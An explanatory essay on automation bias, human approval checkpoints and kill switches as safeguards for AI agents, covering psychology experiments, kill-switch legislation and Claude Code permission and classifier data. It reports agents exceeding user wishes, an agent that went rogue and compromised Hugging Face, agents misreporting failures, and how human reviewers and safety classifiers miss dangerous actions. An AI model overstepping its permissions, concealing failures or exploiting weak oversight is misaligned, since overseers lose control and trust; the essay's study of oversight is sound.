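# Automation bias and mandatory kill switches as conditions of human accountability for AI agents

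## AI agents, human approval and the power to stop them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running commands or making payments. Companies already use agents to write software, deal with customers and automate office work, often with little supervision. Someone still has to answer for what the agents do, and companies and regulators rely on two safeguards to keep that possible, both of which depend on someone paying attention. One is human approval, in which a person reviews an important action beforehand and allows or blocks it. The other is a kill switch, a technical means of halting the agent from outside.

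### What makes a system an agent

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, describes them as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, used a stricter test for inclusion. A product had to work with minimal oversight, break high-level goals into subgoals, change its environment directly, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. A tool here is software through which the AI model can act on other systems, such as a database connection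 or a payment service.

Suppose a wholesaler tells an agent to pay this week's invoices and gives it two tools, one that edits the company's supplier database and one that sends payments from its bank account. The agent opens an invoice, finds that the account number differs from the one on file, updates the file, sends the money and goes on to the next invoice. A chatbot given the same invoices could only produce text, such as a note that the supplier seems to have changed banks. A clerk would still have to update the database and send the payment.

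Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. At the wholesaler, the clerk's typing was an unintended safeguard, which the agent removes.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of things its tools and permissions allow, from its *autonomy*, the degree to which it can decide how to proceed. The wholesaler's agent could not change an account number if it had read-only access to the database, however freely it planned its work. If it had full access, it could do a lot of damage even while following a rigid script that left it almost nothing to decide.

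Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) add in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. The wholesaler could buy the best model on the market and still require a clerk to approve every payment. If the agent pays suppliers unsupervised, somebody at the company chose that arrangement or let it stand, and any later inquiry into responsibility can start by identifying that person.

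### Four levels of human involvement

Scales of automation are much older than language models. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the engineering body SAE later set levels for driving automation. Feng and colleagues based their five levels on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. IMDA draws on their work but uses four levels.

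In practice, these levels differ in the number and placement of their checkpoints, which are points where an agent must wait for a human to approve, change or reject an action.

| Level in IMDA's framework | What the person does | Checkpoint? | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Yes, at every action | The clerk approves each lookup, edit and payment |
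| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | Yes, at significant steps | The clerk approves edits and payments, but not lookups |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | Yes, but few | The clerk sees only payments above a set amount, or an attempt to delete the database |
| Agent operates, human observes | Watches, or audits afterwards | No | The clerk reads the log on Friday |

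The third level requires the most judgment from whoever sets the approval threshold. If the wholesaler requires approval above $10,000, sixty payments of $9,000 will go out without anyone seeing them. At the fourth level, the agent never waits for a person's approval. Feng and colleagues give their "observer" little more than an emergency off switch, so any protection a checkpoint would have provided has to come from that switch or from limits on the agent's tools.

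One agent can sit at different levels for different tasks, so it makes more sense to ask about the level for a particular task, such as making payments, than for the agent as a whole. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent works with the employee who asked and no engineer takes part, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. Only people handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

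IMDA does not recommend keeping everything at the first level, even for cautious companies. Continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and people who must approve things all day grow tired of alerts and start to trust the system too much. Limiting the agent's autonomy does not remove this risk. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, lists over-reliance as a risk at Level 1 of an autonomy scale, where people still make most of the decisions.

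### How inattention can defeat both safeguards

Automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments, is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) links this bias to a good track record, which leads people to over-trust the system. That makes the bias hard to fix by improving the agent, because reviewers stay more alert when an agent errs often.

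A kill switch is a technical control that halts an agent, or cuts off what it needs to act, without relying on the agent's own decisions. At the wholesaler, it could cancel the agent's login at the bank. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window would not count, because whether the agent stopped would depend on how its model handled the message.

Accountability means having to explain and answer for an outcome, and to bear consequences for it. An agent cannot bear consequences such as losing a job or paying damages. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

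Now suppose the new account number on the invoice came from a fraudster. The wholesaler runs its agent at the second level, so the payment waits for the clerk's approval. The agent has paid four hundred invoices correctly, this is her fortieth request of the day, and the screen shows a familiar supplier and an ordinary sum. She approves it. A kill switch will not recover the money after that. IMDA lists payments, along with permanent deletions and outgoing messages, among the irreversible actions that call for a checkpoint.

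A kill switch could still prevent the next fraudulent payment, if someone used it. But the company's records show a routine payment that a human approved, so nobody has a reason to look further. The company relied on the clerk to check payments and, without planning to, also relied on her to raise the alarm. The fraud can continue until the real supplier calls to ask why it hasn't been paid.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the clerk misses one bad payment in ten and that the company fails to use its kill switch in one emergency in ten. If the two failures were independent, a bad payment would get past both safeguards about one time in a hundred. But if the company learns of emergencies only through the clerk, it won't use the switch when she misses a bad payment, so the switch adds no protection in those cases and one bad payment in ten still gets through.

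A kill switch need not wait for a person. The wholesaler could write a rule that blocks any payment to an account whose details changed in the past week, and the rule would work as well on the fortieth request as on the first. IMDA similarly recommends automated monitoring alongside human review, and denial by default when no supervisor is reachable or when an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. Automatic rules are also the only plausible way to stop an agent that can finish a batch of payments before a person has read the first alert.

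This reply is good but incomplete. With a rule, the stop no longer depends on the clerk's attention, but someone still has to foresee that an account number might be changed, choose a week as the period, and resist switching the rule off after it delays a few legitimate payments. Whether that is easier than reading forty approval requests a day is partly an empirical question, though a company can at least examine a rule without time pressure, before the money moves.

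### Capability, authority and duty

Someone who notices the problem also needs the *capability*, the *authority* and the *duty* to stop it. Suppose a technician on the wholesaler's night shift sees the agent making one payment after another at two in the morning. She has the capability to stop it because she has the password that cancels its bank login. But if company policy reserves that decision for the finance director, who is asleep, she lacks the authority. And if no policy tells either of them to act on what they see, neither has a duty to stop it.

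The authority, the ability and the duty to stop an agent can each exist without the others. A finance director may have the authority to halt the agent but not know how. A technician may have both the password and permission to use it, yet still hesitate, because halting a healthy payment run will bring complaints, while letting a suspicious one continue is easy to excuse as waiting for more information. A duty to halt suspicious runs makes that excuse harder to use. It also makes it easier to hold the technician accountable, since it is hard to blame someone for not stopping an agent if nobody told her to.

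On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to order the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whose argument Small Wars Journal summarised in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), saw a problem of authority. He objected that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. The episode also exposed a weakness in capability, since Anthropic had no means of cutting off only the users the order covered.

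Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, large AI companies would have to "maintain a technical capability" to stop their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security "may order" them to use it after certain incidents, and a company that receives an order "shall" confirm that it has carried the order out. The text does not oblige the Secretary to give an order, or a company to stop its system before receiving one, so the firmest duties in the bill are to keep a working switch and to obey an order to use it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill-switch proposals in general leave unclear who would activate the switch, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

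### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Agents have become better at working alone. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer models can now complete much longer tasks. The longer an agent can work without help, the fewer natural occasions a person has to check what it is doing.

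Outsiders knew little about the safeguards around these products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from Lieu's office, Lieu described a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", with financial transactions as his first example. His office added that no existing rule required developers of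 the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervention. In an article promoting the bill, Lieu wrote that "[e]mergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", an argument for settling the matter in advance that is hard to fault on its own terms.

Congress has acted more slowly than AI agents have developed. In September Senator John Kennedy was preparing a separate kill-switch bill, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it. Lieu wanted his bill passed before the end of the year, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November.

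## What automation bias is and how it has been measured

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who did much of the early research on automation bias, used the term for treating a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. This failing is only one possible reason the wholesaler's clerk approved the fraudulent payment. Forty requests in a day might also have worn her out, or she might have reasoned, sensibly, that an agent with four hundred correct payments was probably right again.

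The bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an *error of commission* by acting on wrong automated advice, as the clerk would if she approved the payment even though the screen showed the supplier's old account number beside the new one. A person makes an *error of omission* by missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. If the agent highlighted suspicious invoices and the clerk read only those, she would miss any fraud the agent had not highlighted.

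### Complacency, fatigue and anchoring

Other lapses can look much like automation bias to an observer. One is automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable. The clerk shows it when she stops reading the Friday log because it has shown no problems for months.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated approval requests, and it can occur without any trust in the machine. By the end of a long afternoon, a clerk who distrusts the agent may still approve its requests without reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this fatigue to agents that repeatedly ask users for permission to continue.

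Anchoring is the tendency to favor the first answer one sees, whether it comes from a computer or a colleague, and it can contribute to automation bias. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it first.

Distinguishing automation bias from fatigue matters because they need different remedies. Cutting the number of requests should reduce fatigue, but a rested clerk who handles five requests a day can still trust the agent when the invoice contradicts it.

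### When trusting the machine is good reasoning

If the agent is right about 99 payments in 100, a clerk who approves everything without looking will also be right 99% of the time, and it is not obvious that she is doing anything wrong. In some fields the machine is more accurate than people. Medical Economics reported, in an article about an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of them. When a system is consistently better on its own, pairing it with a person can make the results worse, presumably because the person sometimes overrules a correct answer.

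Whether the clerk should check a payment depends on what an error costs and what a check costs. Suppose 1% of the agent's payments are bad, each bad payment loses the company $10,000, and a proper check uses $5 of the clerk's time and catches nine bad payments in ten. Blind approval then costs an average of $100 per payment, while checking costs about $15, made up of $5 for her time and $10 for the bad payments she still misses. If the agent were ordering $20 boxes of printer paper with the same accuracy, blind approval would cost an average of 20 cents per order, and a $5 check would waste money.

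The decision is harder when the clerk checks and finds something odd. Suppose her check also wrongly flags 5% of good payments. Out of 10,000 payments, she will flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 85% of the payments she flags are fine. If she dismisses every flag, she will usually be right, and experience will seem to confirm her habit. But each dismissal costs the company about $1,500 on average, while a phone call to the supplier would cost a few dollars.

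Reliance on a machine becomes bias when it stops responding to things that should change it, such as the size of a payment or an account number that doesn't match. A good overall record can't show whether reliance is biased, and neither can a single bad approval, which might be bad luck. Experimenters therefore plant errors in the machine's output and give participants a second source of information that the participants know is correct. Those who still follow the machine can't claim that it was more likely to be right.

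### The flight simulator experiments

Some of the earliest evidence came from professional pilots. In a 1992 full-flight simulation, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave crews an engine emergency in which the automated monitoring pointed to one engine and the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Three quarters of the crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message while the other instruments showed normal readings. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

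People also miss things without automation, so researchers needed to know how much automation contributed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and figures.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when the plane passed certain points on a map, or when any of four gauges went into the red. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

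| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 follows by subtraction from Skitka's other figures. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

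Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning for cockpit design.

The students with the aid still did better overall, giving about eleven more correct responses on the routine events and about six fewer on the events where the aid failed. If people behaved the same way however often the aid failed, which is doubtful, it would stop improving their overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. But this calculation treats every error as equally bad. A company would be worse off with an agent that saved a few minutes on each of 88 invoices but lost $10,000 on each of six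 others.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but they estimated about 81% and 82%. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka used written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant to try to find out whether people who wrongly follow an automated aid have ignored the gauges or have looked at them and believed the aid instead. Two hundred students in all read about a conflict between a computer and some gauges, and were told how reliable each was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the three averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. When students saw both sources together, they had no general preference for the computer and tended to pick the more reliable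 source. Skitka concluded that people commit errors of commission mainly because they don't check.

In the car and nuclear scenarios, students leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something. This could weaken checkpoints, because an agent's requests are nearly always proposals to act. In the nuclear scenario, however, the action was an emergency shutdown, so the same leaning might favour using a kill switch, at least among students who don't have to answer for a blackout.

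### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and proposed that both arise from limited attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people take some away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. On this view, the two overlap because the same inattention can weaken monitoring, which is complacency, and lead to a bad decision, which is automation bias.

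The joystick task in Skitka's experiment matters because it gave the students something else to do, as most reviewers have. A clerk whose only job was to watch one agent make one payment might do much better, but employing her that way would defeat the purpose of buying the agent.

The attention account is a little broader than Skitka's explanation because it also covers people who do look. A reviewer can open the right screen and read the right number without taking it in. This is a problem for anyone who audits oversight, because a log can record that the clerk opened the invoice but not whether she thought about it.

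### Doctors and wrong advice

Most of the later evidence comes from medicine. In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies from health care, aviation and research on human-computer interaction. They estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors on their own would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

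PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, cites another finding from the same review, that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time. The rate is low, but it matters because these clinicians had already found the right answer.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

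Some experiments have found far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

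The researchers invented the AI suggestions, which were wrong on 30% of mammograms. No hospital would keep a real system with that error rate. The figures measure how doctors respond to advice they think comes from an AI, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how many cancers its own product will cause it to miss.

Language models can give fluent explanations, which might make their errors easier or harder to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According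 to the trial's registration on MedPath, they intended the errors to be identifiable by trained doctors.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* noted that using ChatGPT was optional and that about 70% of doctors in both groups used it.

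The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. A hospital also can't use the result to judge whether its doctors would be better off without ChatGPT.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would learn from experience that an AI was wrong. In two experiments, participants decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for no one in the second. The doctors trusted the labels in both experiments, and in the second they failed to notice that the treatment was useless.

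This result is hard to explain as a mere failure to look. Skitka's students chose sensibly when someone told them how reliable each source was. The doctors had to work that out from a series of outcomes, while the AI's labels suggested what to expect. A clerk who oversees an agent is usually in the doctors' position, because the agent's requests don't come with its error rate.

### Users, designs and organisations

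*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the causes of automation bias into user, technical design and organisational factors. Its user-level case is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires the driver to keep paying attention. Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested it in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had missed exits because he was busy with emails and calls. The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot happened weeks later, and investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. McNeill presumably knew the system's limits, so ignorance of them only partly explains automation bias.

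Bengio and colleagues' safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. People with a favourable view of AI were less likely to correct its mistakes, as were those for whom a correction took extra effort. That effort depends on how the system is designed. If a clerk can approve a payment with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the design favours approval whether or not the payment is correct.

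According to a NASA lecture, a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, because people lose track of the situation. Kahn and colleagues compare the aircraft makers Airbus, whose flight computers hold pilots within set limits, and Boeing, which traditionally leaves pilots more room to override. They see risks in both approaches and advise manufacturers to apply whichever they choose consistently, so that a pilot who moves to a newer model doesn't have to guess what it will do.

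The organisational case compares two American weapon systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can detect, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles, and can do much of this automatically. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's policies and training produced a bias towards the system, while the Navy's produced a bias towards the human.

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later reported that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The operators were following their training, so automation bias is hard to describe as a weakness of character.

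The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Aegis data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as harm from a bias against the automation. An organisation that only tells its staff to trust themselves more may replace one kind of error with the other. Two weapon systems with different missions are weak evidence about organisations in general, but they show that an institution can build a preference for one kind of error into its procedures.

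A whole institution can also over-rely on a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that contained no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. When the records made no sense, managers preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves rather than question the system.

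### What training, explanations and warnings achieve

Skitka tested several remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and told another group that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

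Only the lesson about errors reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed. Those who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six, still more than 40%, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check. Being ordered to check (3.31) made no reliable difference, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or a second crew member. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because people have nothing to be suspicious of when the aid is silent.

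The second crew member's failure should worry companies that plan to have two people sign off on everything an agent does. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch instruments, so their attention was divided, but most second approvers also have other work.

Longer training may not solve the problem either. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The course may still have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which fits the simulator results if "prevent" means "eliminate".

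Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. In aviation, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and bias in experts as well as novices, and ordinary practice did not eliminate the complacency. Expertise probably helps most when it lets people see at a glance that an answer is wrong, and less when it only gives them good reasons to feel too busy to check.

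The NASA lecture recommends transparency, meaning the system shows what it is doing so that people can follow the situation and take over if necessary. But in research that Columbia DBMI describes, a language model's explanations led to particularly strong deference when doctors saw them first.

These findings need not conflict. An explanation can prompt the clerk to check the change if it shows her evidence, such as the old and new account numbers side by side and the date of the change. If it only states confidently that the supplier has changed banks, it can discourage her from checking. The Columbia research also suggests that having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's is an easy precaution.

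Warnings seem to work better when they identify the cases that need attention. In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction, so students could not use it to tell which ones were wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested more specific warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

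The result is encouraging, but the traffic light gave doctors new evidence from three other models as well as a reminder to be careful. The doctors may have checked the doubtful cases more closely, or they may have switched their trust from ChatGPT to the light. If they switched, the benefit would disappear whenever the light was green and the advice was wrong, which is most likely when all of the models make the same mistake. Another option is to give people a reason to care about accuracy. In a separate experiment, Skitka's group reduced errors by telling students that they would have to account for their performance.

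### From one decision to hours of supervision

In all of these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, and most gave participants a fair chance to find it. Skitka's students had gauges that were always accurate. A clerk who supervises an agent may have no equally reliable source, because much of her evidence comes through the agent. If the agent updates the supplier file before it requests the payment, the two will match, and a conscientious clerk who compares them will feel reassured. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can also give misleading accounts of their actions, including reports that conceal failures.

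An agent's mistake may also span several decisions. It might look up the wrong supplier at step three, draft a sensible email to that supplier at step eight and propose an ordinary payment at step twelve. To catch the error at step twelve, the clerk has to remember or reconstruct the earlier steps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers must follow the agent's plan, its tools and its intermediate results, which often arrive faster than anyone can read them, while doing their own work. This is harder than a doctor's task of working through six written cases in 75 minutes.

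The experimenters also planted errors far more often than a company would tolerate. The aid failed on 12% of events in Skitka's simulator, the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's study, and half of the recommendations given to some of Qazi's doctors contained errors. Experimenters need frequent errors to get useful measurements within an hour. A good agent might make one serious mistake in a thousand actions, and a reviewer who has seen 999 correct actions has had little practice at catching mistakes. The laboratory figures could therefore understate the share of errors that reviewers miss at work, even if they overstate the total harm.

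Short experiments reveal little about skills that fade over months. Mitchell and colleagues point to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must take over. Bengio and colleagues' safety report cites evidence of this from colonoscopy, where doctors' rate of detecting growths without AI fell by about six percentage points after they had worked with it for several months. This is a loss of skill rather than automation bias, because the doctors had no AI advice to accept. But it would leave them less able to recognise bad advice.

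It is also unclear whether automation bias grows or shrinks with long use. A reviewer who once approved a disastrous payment may check everything for a year, while one who has been lucky may stop checking. An hour in a simulator is too short to show such changes, so better evidence will have to come from people who approve agents' actions as part of their ordinary work.

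## How human approval of agent actions fails, and what improves it

Software developers were the first people to approve agents' actions in large numbers, so most of the evidence from ordinary work comes from them. Much of it concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

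### A test with 1,053 reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these requests with "auto mode" for its individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, reviews proposed actions and sorts them into safe and dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons, mainly an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

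Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

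The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers rejected. They agreed on the other 247, stopping 137 and allowing 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
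| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both the classifier and the testers, and stopped a command if either objected, would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than with the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed.

The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

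But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had just started still approved about five in six dangerous commands. On these figures, human approval would be a poor safeguard even without fatigue.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad approval couldn't damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask for approval. A reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100% in the experiment, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless ones.

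The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a bank's engineers would check a change to the bank's own systems. It is much better evidence that a person can fail to stop a dangerous command even when the command and a "reject" button are both on the screen.

### What the classifier misses

An earlier engineering account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives some false-alarm figures and makes more modest claims for the classifier. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check cut that to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

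The two checks together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

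The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanation of the action. Anthropic left out the explanation so that it couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Human reviewers usually read the explanation and often read little else.

The engineers warned that the classifier could not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Few testers showed the care this requires, so the advice can work only if these reviews are rarer than ordinary permission requests and look different from them. Someone at the company also has to be accountable for whatever the classifier lets through.

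### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This suggests that many click through by reflex, but the rate alone can't show it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user might approve more than 97%. The experiment is more worrying because testers approved 86% of the commands they should have rejected.

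Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user can reject a safe plan because it takes a dull approach or starts with the wrong feature. Still, the figure shows that these users don't approve everything.

Users' efforts to avoid permission requests are better evidence that the requests wear them down. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. If a company requires more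 approvals, its staff may therefore end up reviewing fewer actions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

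### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who use Claude Code a lot gradually stop approving its actions one at a time. Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.

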